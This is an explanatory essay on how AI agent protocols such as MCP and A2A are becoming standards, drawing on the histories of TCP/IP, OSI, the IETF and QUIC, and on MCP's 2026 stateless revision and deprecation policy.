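# What the History of Technical Standards Suggests for AI Agent Protocols

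## What agent protocols do and how a technical standard comes about

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, usually through tools, toward a goal someone gave it. An agent that plans a trip may need to search for flights, read a calendar and charge a card, and each of these probably depends on software from a different company. The agent and the software need shared rules for finding out what is available, making requests, and returning answers or errors. A protocol is a set of rules for these messages and for what each program must do when it receives them. The web runs on a protocol called HTTP. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, argued that agents need an equivalent for negotiating, handing over tasks and proving identity.

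The two most widely adopted agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an AI application find and use outside tools and data. A2A, which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. It is not yet settled how such protocols should become standards that keep products from different makers working together and include rules meant to limit harm. Engineers, companies and governments have faced similar problems with the Internet's protocols, Wi-Fi and the connectors on consumer devices.

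### The connection arithmetic

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to use 50 tools. Without a shared protocol, someone has to write a connection for each pair, which means 10 × 50 = 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which means 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. In general, N applications and M tools require N × M connections without a shared protocol and N + M implementations with one. The gap widens as tools are added, since a fifty-first tool requires 10 new connections without the protocol but only one new implementation with it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a response to this N × M problem.

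The 500 is an upper bound, since few applications use every tool. A protocol also saves no work when there is only one application, because connecting it to 50 tools takes 50 custom connections or 51 implementations of the protocol. A company that controls one end of every connection may therefore see little reason to want a standard. When agents delegate to one another, the number of possible connections is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 separately built agents. Only separately written products count, so a firm that runs ten thousand copies of one agent still has just one implementation to write.

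Real figures for the saving are scarce. In *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, Rijo (2026) reported an estimate from Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising-technology company Adform. He estimated that custom integrations for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard. The standard would reduce the work by a factor of five to seven, a little under the factor of eight in the example above. This is one executive's estimate, and agents in advertising have mostly yet to achieve the saving because two protocols are competing and, according to Schlosser, neither runs at scale.

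### One tool call, step by step

In an MCP exchange, the application that contains the model runs an MCP client, and the tool sits behind an MCP server. For example, when a user asks a bookkeeping assistant which invoices are overdue, the assistant is the application running the client, and the tool that looks up invoices sits behind the server.

The client first requests a list of tools from the accounting system's server. The server returns the list, in which each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might be a tool for finding invoices, with a single input, "status", that can be paid, open or overdue. The application passes these descriptions to the model. The model selects the invoice tool and fills in "overdue", and the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and that input. The server runs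 the search and returns a structured result or an error, which the model uses to write its answer to the user.

*Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) reduces the protocol to the same sequence of asking what a remote system offers, invoking one operation, and receiving a structured answer. Since a revision in July 2026, each request has carried everything a server needs to process it, so a provider can spread requests over many machines.

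The client stands between the model and the tool, so the application can refuse a call or ask the user first. The tool's description is free text that a model reads and acts on, whereas older protocols mostly passed fixed fields to programs that could do only one thing with them.

### One delegated task, step by step

A2A covers communication with another agent that has its own model and tools. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 1.0, which the steps below follow. The sample request comes from *A2A v1.0*, the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for developers.

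1. **Agent card.** The client, which is the agent that wants something done, fetches a small file from a standard location on the other agent's web domain. This agent card lists the remote agent's skills, the addresses and protocol versions it supports, and the ways in which a caller can prove its identity.
2. **Delegation.** The client authenticates itself and sends a message. In the sample, the message asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.
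3. **Status.** The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through defined states, such as submitted and working. If the route agent needed a departure time, it could set the task to "input required" and wait; a similar state covers missing credentials. The client can check back, keep a live stream open or ask for a notification. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.
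4. **Result.** The output comes back as an artifact, which may be a document, an image or structured data. Here it would be the route.

The client receives only what the remote agent returns and never sees its reasoning, memory or tools. Xiong and colleagues consider this opacity the central design choice in A2A and also see a drawback in it. It lets companies cooperate without exposing their internals, but when a delegated job goes wrong, it makes it harder to find the fault and decide who is liable.

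Scott Gerlach, co-founder of the security company StackHawk, compares MCP to a plumber using their own tools to move a sink, and A2A to the plumber calling in other trades to plaster and paint the wall (CBINEWS, *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群*, 2026). Rao Surapaneni of Google says MCP works well for a single department with full access to its data and tools, while A2A is for work that crosses organizational silos (The Information, *Panel Recap*). The two overlap in practice, because a developer can put a whole agent behind an MCP tool.

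### How a specification becomes a standard

A specification is the document that states a protocol's rules. It becomes a standard when enough products follow it or when it is adopted through a recognized procedure, and the two do not always happen together. A de facto standard is one that is widely used, whether or not a standards body has approved it.

One company can write and publish a specification alone, as Anthropic did with MCP and Google did with A2A. This is the fastest route, and it leaves that company in control of later changes. A consortium shares control among several firms, which usually pay to be members. For example, the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), which was founded by companies, maintains the USB specifications and licenses the USB logos.

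An open-source foundation holds the code, the trademarks and the rules for contributing, while volunteer and company engineers do the work in public. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, it said the move would provide a framework for open collaboration, intellectual property management and long-term stewardship. Xiong and colleagues argue that interoperability depends on such durable procedures for versions, conformance and changes no less than on the message formats.

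Standards bodies have a set procedure for agreeing and publishing specifications. Three come up repeatedly in the history of networking:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in which anyone may take part, publishes the core protocols of the Internet and has begun to discuss agents too.
- The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes the 802.11 radio standards that Wi-Fi products use.
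- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for web pages, such as the style language CSS.

The remaining route is law. Governments seldom write technical specifications themselves. More often they require one that already exists, as the European Union did when it required a USB-C port on new phones from the end of 2024.

A single protocol can take several of these routes in turn. A2A moved from one company to a foundation within three months. It also builds on older standards that took the slow route. It runs over HTTP, and the standard location of the agent card follows an IETF document. Every agent protocol builds on existing standards, and most of the argument is about the layer it adds.

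### Why one specification tends to win, and why it stays

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. Almost all of a protocol's value comes from this effect. Suppose that 40 of 50 tools support protocol A and the other 10 support protocol B. A new application can reach 40 tools by implementing A but only 10 by implementing B, so a developer would choose B only if it were far better. The next toolmaker sees that more applications use A and chooses it too. Each choice strengthens the case for the next, so a small early lead can decide which protocol becomes the standard. This process doesn't ensure that the better or safer design wins.

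MCP's early history fits the pattern. It had a five-month start on A2A, and then Anthropic's largest competitor adopted it. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates OpenAI's support to March 2025 in its toolkit for building agents, with other developer products following in May and August and a developer mode for ChatGPT in September. A toolmaker who had written one MCP server could then offer it to customers of both companies. The market is so concentrated that a few such decisions can tip it toward one protocol. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, used figures from the data firm Sensor Tower to find that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the AI agent sector in May 2026. In a summary of its opinion, the authority warned of risks to competition where a single operator governs the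 technical standards that agents need.

Switching costs then hold a standard in place. They include everything a user or company must redo or give up to move to an alternative, such as rewriting software, retraining and losing data. Lock-in occurs when these costs are so large that users stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Even a protocol's own maintainers can find change slow. In March 2026, A2A's maintainers released version 1.0, which renamed operations and changed how a message marks its type, so software written for the earlier version could misread the new one. Everyone in the project wanted the change, and the software libraries shipped with a compatibility mode. Even so, the Agentic AI Foundation's guide notes that the JavaScript library reached 1.0 four months after the specification was final, and it advises developers to plan for such gaps. Moving to a rival's protocol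 would be harder, since no one would coordinate the move and the first to switch would lose contact with everyone who had stayed.

The pressure to settle on a single standard is limited, though, because a product can support two protocols. If all 60 products in the opening example did so, they would need 120 implementations, which is twice the work of one standard but still under a quarter of the 500 custom connections needed without a standard. Two rival standards do more harm when each product supports only one of them, because half the market may then be unable to connect to the other half.

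### Four words that are easy to confuse

A conformance test checks whether one product follows the specification. Interoperability is the ability of independently made products to work together without custom work for each pair. A product can conform without being interoperable. In A2A, for example, a client states which version of the protocol it uses, and a server that lacks that version must return a particular error. A server that returns the error has followed the specification, but the two products still cannot work together. Products can also work together but fail the test if their developers misread the specification in the same way.

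A security requirement is a rule meant to stop an attacker from reading, altering or misusing an exchange. For example, MCP requires each access token, the digital pass that a client presents, to be tied to a single server, so that a server cannot pass it on for use elsewhere. A safety requirement is a rule meant to limit harm from the agent's own actions. If the bookkeeping assistant misunderstands its user and deletes a year of invoices with a valid token over an encrypted connection, there is no attacker and no security requirement has been broken. A rule that a person must approve deletions would have helped. Security and safety overlap when an attacker tricks an agent into a harmful action, but a protocol can cover one thoroughly and omit the other.

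### The field since November 2024

Anthropic owned MCP for its first year, then contributed it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which operates under the Linux Foundation. AgentScout's *AI Agent Ecosystem Intelligence* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg as supporting members. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A joined the foundation in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presented the move as protection against control by any single vendor. The AAIF now houses both leading protocols, and its founders and supporters include the three companies that dominate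 the agent market.

New proposals keep appearing alongside those two. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many, including Agentic Resource Discovery, which was released in the summer of 2026 with authors from Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It covers how agents find services, and Branscombe points out that whoever controls that step can influence which services are easy to find. *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (葉, 2026) adds newer proposals for interfaces and authorization. Confusingly, three separate protocols are called ACP.

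| Protocol | Origin | What it connects or settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, November 2024 | An AI application and its tools or data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, April 2025 | One agent and another |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | IBM | One agent and another; now part of A2A's direction |
| AGNTCY | Cisco, later the Linux Foundation | Discovery and identity of agents |
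| Agent Network Protocol | Open-source project | One agent and another |
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Finding tools and services |
| Agent Transport Protocol (AGTP) | Proposal | Agent traffic without HTTP |
| Agent Client Protocol (ACP) | Zed, a maker of code editors | Coding agents and code editors |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Agents and shops |
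| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google with Shopify, Walmart and others, January 2026 | Agents and shops |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, 2025 | Payments by agents |
| x402 | Coinbase | Cryptocurrency payments |
| A2UI | Google | Charts and other interface elements that an agent displays |
| Personal Agent Protocol (PAP) | Meta and Sierra, draft of October 2026 | Whom an agent acts for and what it may do |

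Observers disagree about what this amounts to. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described it to Branscombe as a "land grab". *The Agent Interoperability Landscape* describes 2025 as a year of rapid consolidation, and Xiong and colleagues see a stack of complementary layers more than a contest. Both sides have a point, but about different layers. The field has largely settled on how agents reach tools, where MCP has no rival of similar size, and on how they delegate to each other, where IBM's protocol has merged into A2A. It has not settled on how to handle shopping, discovery and identity. Google's and OpenAI's commerce protocols, for example, remain separate and do not interoperate.

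The large firms are still forming new groups. On December 7, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion invited others to join a consortium for exchanging data between agents. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (2026), which cites Reuters, the group promises wider support for existing and emerging standards. But it says conversation histories and memories may reasonably stay inside one platform.

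### How much use the protocols get

In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) counted 26 organizations that build or deploy agents among the 31 that had reported under an international code of conduct for advanced AI. The count does not show which protocols they use.

The evidence that MCP is in real use is strong, though most of it comes from interested parties. 葉 reports a count of more than 10,000 public MCP servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) put MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, after they more than doubled in a single month. The foundation gave no starting number, so the base may have been small, but tool calls happen only when someone uses the protocol. AgentScout's figure of 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, for March 2026, deserves less weight,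 because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and because AgentScout dates the first MCP specification to November 2025, a year late.

Most of A2A's figures are counts of supporters. Google named more than 50 partners at the launch in April 2025 and more than 100 companies that June. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* gave over 150 for the end of the first year, and the project repeated that figure in August 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud services, which is a bigger commitment than being listed as a supporter. The project also reports production use in supply chains and finance but doesn't give volumes.

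A much lower count, that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, appears in an illustration caption in Rijo's explainer on the protocol. The caption does not name the firms, define "use" or give a source, so the count cannot serve as an adoption rate. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that protocols have more declared support than actual use. Google's commerce protocol launched in January 2026 with the backing of a coalition of large retailers and payment companies. Four months later, a scan of more than 3 million websites found it on 26, PPC Land reported.

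### Who should decide

There are four views on who should decide what these specifications contain. The first is that companies should release working code, and whatever protocol developers and users adopt should become the standard. The second is that the specification should go to an open standards body such as the IETF, where outsiders can object before the text is final. The third is that only products formally certified as having passed required tests should carry the protocol's name, its logo or a cryptographic key that other products check. The fourth is that the decision should belong to a public authority, which can force companies to meet costly requirements they would never accept voluntarily.

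## The case for letting working code and adoption decide

The first view is that designers should publish a small protocol that works, see which parts developers rely on and which they work around, and then write down what survived. People who design a protocol for a new kind of program can't know what others will do with it, so a committee that settles every detail in advance is mostly guessing. Mistakes are easiest to fix early, while few products depend on them. Users can also reject a protocol that doesn't help them, since nobody has to implement it.

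The best-known precedent is the contest between TCP/IP and OSI, two sets of protocols for connecting computers from different makers. It ran from the late 1970s to the early 1990s.

### How each side made its protocols

TCP/IP carries today's Internet traffic. IP, the Internet Protocol, moves packets of data across networks, and TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, puts them back in order and resends any that go missing. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the first design in 1974. DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, then paid teams at Stanford, University College London and the engineering firm BBN to implement it separately.

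Their work changed the design. The 1974 version was a single protocol that delivered everything completely and in order. That suited files but not live speech, where a packet that arrives late is useless. In 1978 the designers split the protocol into TCP and IP, so that a voice program could use IP without TCP's guarantees. Programmers also held "bake-offs", where each tried to make their implementation work with everyone else's. The specifications that the Internet came to run on appeared in September 1981, and DARPA's network, the ARPANET, switched to them on January 1, 1983.

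Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) began in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its committees started with a model that divided networking into seven layers, from the signal on the wire up to the application, and published it as a standard in 1984. Other committees wrote protocols for the layers. Delegates came from national standards bodies, and drafts advanced by ballot.

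Telephone carriers favored networks that set up a connection for each conversation and kept track of it, as the phone system did. Many computer makers and researchers preferred to send each packet on its own. The OSI committees often settled disputes by including both options. OSI's equivalent of TCP came in five classes, and the layer below had a version for each side. Two products could therefore both follow OSI and still be unable to communicate, so large buyers had to draw up "profiles" listing the options they wanted.

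### Why the official choice lost

For much of the 1980s, OSI looked likely to win. ISO, the telephone carriers' standards committee and European governments backed it, and the largest computer makers promised products. In 1985 a committee of the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP toward OSI's equivalent, and the US government required OSI in federal purchases from 1990. Even some users of TCP/IP regarded it as a stopgap.

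But the stopgap, TCP/IP, was available, and in 1983 the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of Unix, which many universities already ran. Anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free, while ISO charged for its documents. A site that installed TCP/IP could reach other sites the same day, but an early OSI site had almost no others to reach. By 1992 about a million computers were on the Internet, and OSI products were still late and expensive.

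The contest between TCP/IP and OSI is weaker evidence for leaving standards to the market than the usual account suggests. DARPA paid for TCP/IP's design, several of its implementations and much of Berkeley's work. The Defense Department made TCP/IP its standard in 1982, and ARPANET sites converted because they would otherwise have lost their connection. The National Science Foundation then required TCP/IP on its network for universities. Public officials therefore backed both sides, but the American research agencies backed a protocol that programmers had already made to work. Part of OSI also survives, since the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser descend from its directory standards.

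### What David Clark meant

"Rough consensus and running code", the phrase most often used to sum up this history, came out of a dispute within the winning side. By 1992 engineers expected the Internet to run out of addresses. In June the Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers that oversaw the IETF's work, proposed basing the next version of IP on a protocol from OSI. Many IETF participants objected both to the choice and to a board making it for them. At the IETF's meeting that July, David Clark of MIT, who had led the Internet's protocol design for most of the 1980s, summarized their beliefs on a slide that began "We reject: kings, presidents and voting" and went on to endorse rough consensus and running code.

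"Kings" and "presidents" seem to refer to the board, and "voting" refers to ISO's procedure. Rough consensus means that the chair of a working group judges whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, rather than counting votes. This prevents a majority from simply outvoting a sound objection, or one stubborn person from blocking everyone else. Running code means that a working implementation counts for more than an elegant document. IETF rules from March 1992 already required two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could reach the second of three maturity levels.

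Clark's slogan thus supports only part of the adoption view. Code had to run before the text was final, but a group that anyone could join still had to agree on the text. A company with a large market share got no extra say. The board withdrew its proposal, and the IETF later designed IPv6.

### The IETF's own account of success

In 2008, Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba examined the question more systematically for the same board in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, better known as RFC 5218, its number in the IETF's document series. They called a protocol successful if people use it for its original purpose and at the intended scale, and "wildly successful" if it outgrows either. They worked through eight case studies, including HTTP's victory over Gopher, an older system.

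At the start, it mattered most that a protocol met a real need and could be deployed bit by bit, so that early adopters gained something before everyone else joined. Where rivals were similar in both respects, open code and an open specification decided which succeeded. Technical quality was seldom decisive, and Thaler and Aboba remarked that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's review today. An open process for maintaining the specification also mattered little early on, since many protocols began outside any standards body and went to one later.

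"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) also found that security vulnerabilities did not seem to limit a protocol's initial success, because attackers often take an interest only once it has enough users to be a useful target. Security did matter for wild success, along with room to grow and the ability to add extensions.

Eight cases chosen and judged in hindsight can't establish a general rule. Still, MCP fits their pattern well. It met an obvious need, came with open code, and was useful to a toolmaker as soon as one application supported it. The security finding is the most awkward for the adoption view. It helps explain why a protocol that tries to get everything right first may lose to one that doesn't, but it also means that early popularity isn't a sign of a secure design, or probably of a safe one. People choose an agent protocol for the tools it connects to. They notice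 a missing approval step or log only after an agent has done damage, and the person harmed may be someone who never chose the protocol.

### What MCP changed in July 2026

MCP has closely followed the publish-early approach, and its maintainers have kept revising it in response to developers who use it. The July 28, 2026 version was the fifth and changed the protocol the most, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

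*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that the first design was meant for a single desktop application talking to a tool on the same computer. The two opened a connection, exchanged a handshake and kept a record of the session until the connection closed. Companies then began to run MCP servers on the web, where a provider runs many copies of a server and a load balancer passes each request to whichever copy is free. If a client had opened a session with one copy, the others had no record of it. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy every time or make all the copies share a record of sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* points out that sessions were optional for web servers, but the handshake was required.

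The July revision removed both. When the bookkeeping assistant asks for overdue invoices, its request now includes the protocol version, the assistant's identity and what it can handle, so any copy of the server can answer. A tool that needs to keep data between calls gives the model an identifier to pass back. For example, a shop returns a basket number, which the model includes when adding an item.

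The way servers ask users questions changed similarly. If a tool needs confirmation before it deletes three files, it returns the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A server may now ask only while it is handling a request from the client. As a result, according to the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a user never gets a prompt "out of nowhere".

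The revision also set up a formal framework for extensions, optional additions that two parties use only if both support them. Each extension has its own maintainers and version numbers, so it can change while the core protocol stays the same. The first two official extensions are MCP Apps, which lets a tool show an interactive page inside a chat, and Tasks, which handles work that takes a long time. Tasks had entered the core protocol as an experiment in November 2025. The maintainers reworked it and moved it out of the core because of feedback from early adopters, according to an August 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

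Finally, the maintainers deprecated several features, including Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders to work in; Sampling, which lets a server use the client's AI model; and Logging. Deprecated features still work, but new products shouldn't adopt them.

Outside developers seem to have welcomed the result. Simon Willison, in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), called it the most significant change since launch and built three pieces of MCP software within the week. He had earlier cooled on the protocol because an agent with a command line could do most of the same work. He is only one developer, but his case shows how the users' veto works in practice.

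Engineers might have foreseen the problem with MCP's sessions. HTTP treats each request as self-contained, and web engineers have understood for decades that this makes a service easier to spread over many machines. Nick Cooper, one of MCP's core maintainers, said in the Model Context Protocol blog's release announcement that the protocol now "incorporates lessons from decades of web protocol design". A reviewer who knew those lessons would probably have questioned the sessions in 2024. The proposal to make MCP stateless dates from June 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol site's index of proposals, and the correction took another 13 months, during which developers kept building servers the old way.

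### What the revision broke

Four weeks before the release, the Model Context Protocol blog told developers that nothing would stop working on release day. Existing servers would keep running, and new clients would fall back to the handshake when they connected to old servers.

The trouble came when old clients connected to servers that support only the new version. These clients can connect only through the handshake, so the servers reject them with an error. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) describes this as the problem people actually ran into over the next four months. The affected clients include agents that companies have locked to an old version, internal tools that nobody has updated and desktop applications whose users never update them. Nikhil Tiwari, who makes tools for testing MCP servers, doesn't say how many such clients there are. He advises operators to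 serve both versions until the old traffic is close to zero.

Other breaking changes were smaller. The error number for a missing resource changed, so a client that looks for the old number no longer recognizes the error. Everyone who had built on the experimental version of Tasks had to migrate. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists application state, retries and protection against repeated requests among the concerns that other layers now have to handle. For example, if a connection drops during a payment and the client tries again, the tool's developer has to make sure the card isn't charged twice.

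### Rules for the next change

Until 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no fixed way to retire a feature. The new policy on its official site cites the example of batching (sending several messages at once), which was added in March 2025 and removed that June without a warning period. Large implementers, by contrast, objected to supporting old versions indefinitely, which they called "corrosive tech debt" at a maintainers' meeting.

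Under the policy, anyone who wants to deprecate a feature must write a proposal that gives reasons and explains how users can migrate, or states that they don't need to. Any replacement the proposal names must be in the specification by the time the deprecation takes effect. The feature then stays in the protocol for at least 12 months after the release of the version that deprecated it. The maintainers can shorten this to as little as 90 days for a published or actively exploited vulnerability that they can't fix in place. Roots, Sampling and Logging were among the first deprecations under the policy, and the maintainers can't remove them before July 28, 2027.

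The maintainers removed the handshake and the sessions without such notice, in the same release that introduced the 12-month rule. The Model Context Protocol blog post announcing the release candidate defended this as a change that needed a clean break and said breaking changes should not become the norm. The policy has not yet held back a change that the maintainers badly want.

Under a second rule, a change to how the protocol behaves can't become final until the project's public test suite contains a matching conformance scenario, which is a conformance test in the form of a scripted exchange. The July revision was the first to apply the rule (Carleton, 2026). The suite also scores the official software libraries. A demonstration shows that someone can build a feature, but it reflects only one reading of the text. To write a test, the proposal's supporters must decide exactly what counts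 as correct, and they may discover that they disagree. The proposal behind the rule, SEP-2484, covers only behavior that another program can observe, so a requirement about what a client shows its user may have no test.

The schedule has become more formal too. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027. New features have to be in the text two and a half months before a release, and in the last month only critical fixes can go in, after a full vote of the core maintainers. The lead maintainers can veto the core maintainers' decisions. Users can complain or leave, but adoption doesn't directly settle the details of MCP because a small group decides what changes.

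These rules also cover only the core specification. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, praises the policy but points out that it doesn't cover the tools themselves. A toolmaker who rewrites one sentence of a tool's description can change the behavior of every agent that uses the tool. No version check will detect the change, because the formal list of inputs stays the same. Of the 61,097 MCP tools that Lane had cataloged, 58,937 had a description.

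### When the first design hardens

The main objection to the adoption view is that the first vendor's choices may become permanent before anyone else can review them. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, call this "agentic ossification". They worry most about robots, vehicles and medical devices, which stay in service for years or decades while AI models and their interfaces change within weeks. A medical device may need to be recertified for an update that a chatbot can just download.

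IP, which won the contest with OSI, is the best example of such hardening. Its designers gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Cerf has since recalled that this seemed enough for an experiment, but the experiment never ended. The IETF published IPv6, with vastly more addresses, in 1995. Three decades later, a large share of Internet traffic still uses the old version, even though its flaw has long been well known.

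MCP was not yet that hard to change in July 2026, since its maintainers were still able to remove the handshake 20 months after launch. Each further change will probably be harder. Lane found 20,359 distinct servers in the public registry in August 2026, and 59.5 percent had published only one version. Some of these may be finished and working, but any that their makers have abandoned will never move to a new version of the protocol.

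### QUIC

Supporters of the adoption view can answer with QUIC, a protocol that Google deployed before the IETF redesigned it. QUIC does TCP's job with encryption built in. It sets up connections faster, and a lost packet delays only the part of the page that needs it. Google began testing QUIC on its own services in 2012 and announced it in 2013. Because Google controlled both the Chrome browser and the servers running those services, it could test changes on real traffic and withdraw any that failed.

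This produced evidence that no committee could have gotten from a written design. In *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (2017), Adam Langley and colleagues at Google estimated that QUIC already carried 7 percent of Internet traffic. They found that desktop YouTube viewers using QUIC spent 18 percent less time waiting for video to reload.

Google submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015, and a working group started in 2016. It published the core specification, RFC 9000, in May 2021, about eight years after Google's announcement. Much had changed by then:

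| Feature | Google's version | IETF version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | A method of Google's own | TLS 1.3, the standard that also protects other web connections |
| Purpose | Built around web traffic | A general transport, with web traffic in a separate specification, HTTP/3 |
| Packet numbers | Visible to equipment along the route | Encrypted |
| Connection identifier | One 64-bit number, chosen by the client | Up to 160 bits, chosen by each side and replaceable, which makes a device harder to track between networks |

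Google's engineers had expected some of this. TLS 1.3 didn't exist yet, so they wrote their own encryption setup and planned to replace it. Field experience supported other changes. Langley and colleagues describe how a firewall maker had learned to recognize QUIC by the first byte of its packets. When Google changed one bit of that byte, users behind those firewalls began to lose packets. Equipment that Google didn't control had started to make the protocol hard to change when it was only a few years old. Encrypting more of each packet leaves such equipment less to depend on.

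Google then moved Chrome and its own services to the IETF's version, so its early choices did not become permanent. Morabito and Tatipamula see the same history as a warning, because QUIC needed years of work and a significant redesign before it could serve as a common building block. The two readings are compatible, since deployment showed that the idea worked, and outside review turned a protocol for Google's web traffic into one that others could use for their own purposes.

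QUIC also had advantages that MCP lacks. A browser that failed to connect over QUIC fell back to TCP, so a bad change cut off almost nobody, and Google could replace most of the software at both ends itself. Thousands of unrelated developers wrote the MCP servers now in use, and no company can update them all. The QUIC working group also took more than four and a half years to redesign the protocol and publish it as RFC 9000, over twice as long as MCP has existed.

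## The case for handing the specification to an open standards body

A company that writes a protocol alone hears mostly from its own customers. Supporters of an open standards body also want input from competitors, security specialists and people with nothing to sell. For agent protocols, they usually have the IETF in mind, where anyone can join a group's mailing list without paying or representing a company.

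The IETF post *Agentic AI communications* (January 2026) argues that a standards body combines many people's views into a solution for many uses and vendors, and that the result usually has "far greater reach and adoption" than a single vendor's work. Its author had organized a meeting on agents in Montreal with Jonathan Rosenberg, the lead author of SIP, a protocol that sets up many Internet phone calls. About 125 people attended in person and roughly as many joined online.

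According to the post, standards are needed where one organization's agent interacts with another's, while the way a person talks to an agent can stay specific to that agent. In the post's example, a chatbot that has found a restaurant in Shenzhen asks a booking service's agent for a table. Neither company can settle alone how the second agent gets the user's credentials, how much it learns about the user, or when the user must confirm a payment.

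According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Cullen Jennings of Cisco told a July 2026 meeting that he doubted some uses of agents can be made reasonably secure today and wanted protection well beyond current practice. He cited the IETF's rigor on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, said that dozens of agent frameworks each move messages in their own way and that connecting them takes custom code.

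The IETF's rules also give outsiders some protection. Participants who know that they or their employer hold a patent on a contribution must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. Anyone who thinks a group has ignored a sound objection can appeal, ultimately to the Internet Architecture Board. MCP has a public proposal process too, but its lead maintainers have a veto.

### From a first meeting to an RFC

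The July meeting on a proposed group called agentproto, short for Agent Communication Protocols, shows how IETF work begins. Krishnan (2026, *Agent Communication Protocols*) requested the meeting on May 17, and it was approved on June 11. It was held on July 23 as a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, the IETF's name for a first open discussion of a topic. Wood (2026) explains in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* that a BoF meant to form a group has to confirm that there is enough consensus and energy, and that the scope is tight enough.

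If it does, the organizers revise a charter, a short text that lists what the group will produce and what it must leave alone. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which includes the directors of the IETF's subject areas, publishes the draft for comment and then decides. In early 2026, for example, it invited comments on IETF's *WG Review* (2026), the draft charter of a group working on an unrelated protocol.

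A chartered IETF group works from Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post. Posting a draft gives it no official standing, and it expires after six months. In July the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed 12 drafts related to agents. The group adopts a draft as its starting point and revises it on the mailing list until the chairs judge that it has rough consensus. An area director then reviews the text, and the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to object. Specialist reviewers, including a security team, usually read it during this period.

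Finally, the IESG votes. Any director can enter a "discuss", an objection that normally blocks the document until the authors resolve it or the director withdraws it. After approval, professional editors prepare the text and publish it as an RFC. An RFC never changes after publication, so a correction to the protocol requires a new RFC. A new protocol starts as a Proposed Standard. It can become an Internet Standard once independent implementations work together and it is widely used, though many important protocols never do.

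### What authors must write about security

Every RFC must have a Security Considerations section. For years, many authors met this rule with one sentence saying that the memo did not discuss security. In 2003, Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver's RFC 3552 set out what the section must cover. Authors must describe which attacks are out of scope and why, which of the remaining attacks the protocol prevents, and which it is still open to. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay, man-in-the-middle attacks, and the insertion, deletion or modification of messages. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks and explain what risk remains for users once the protections are in place.

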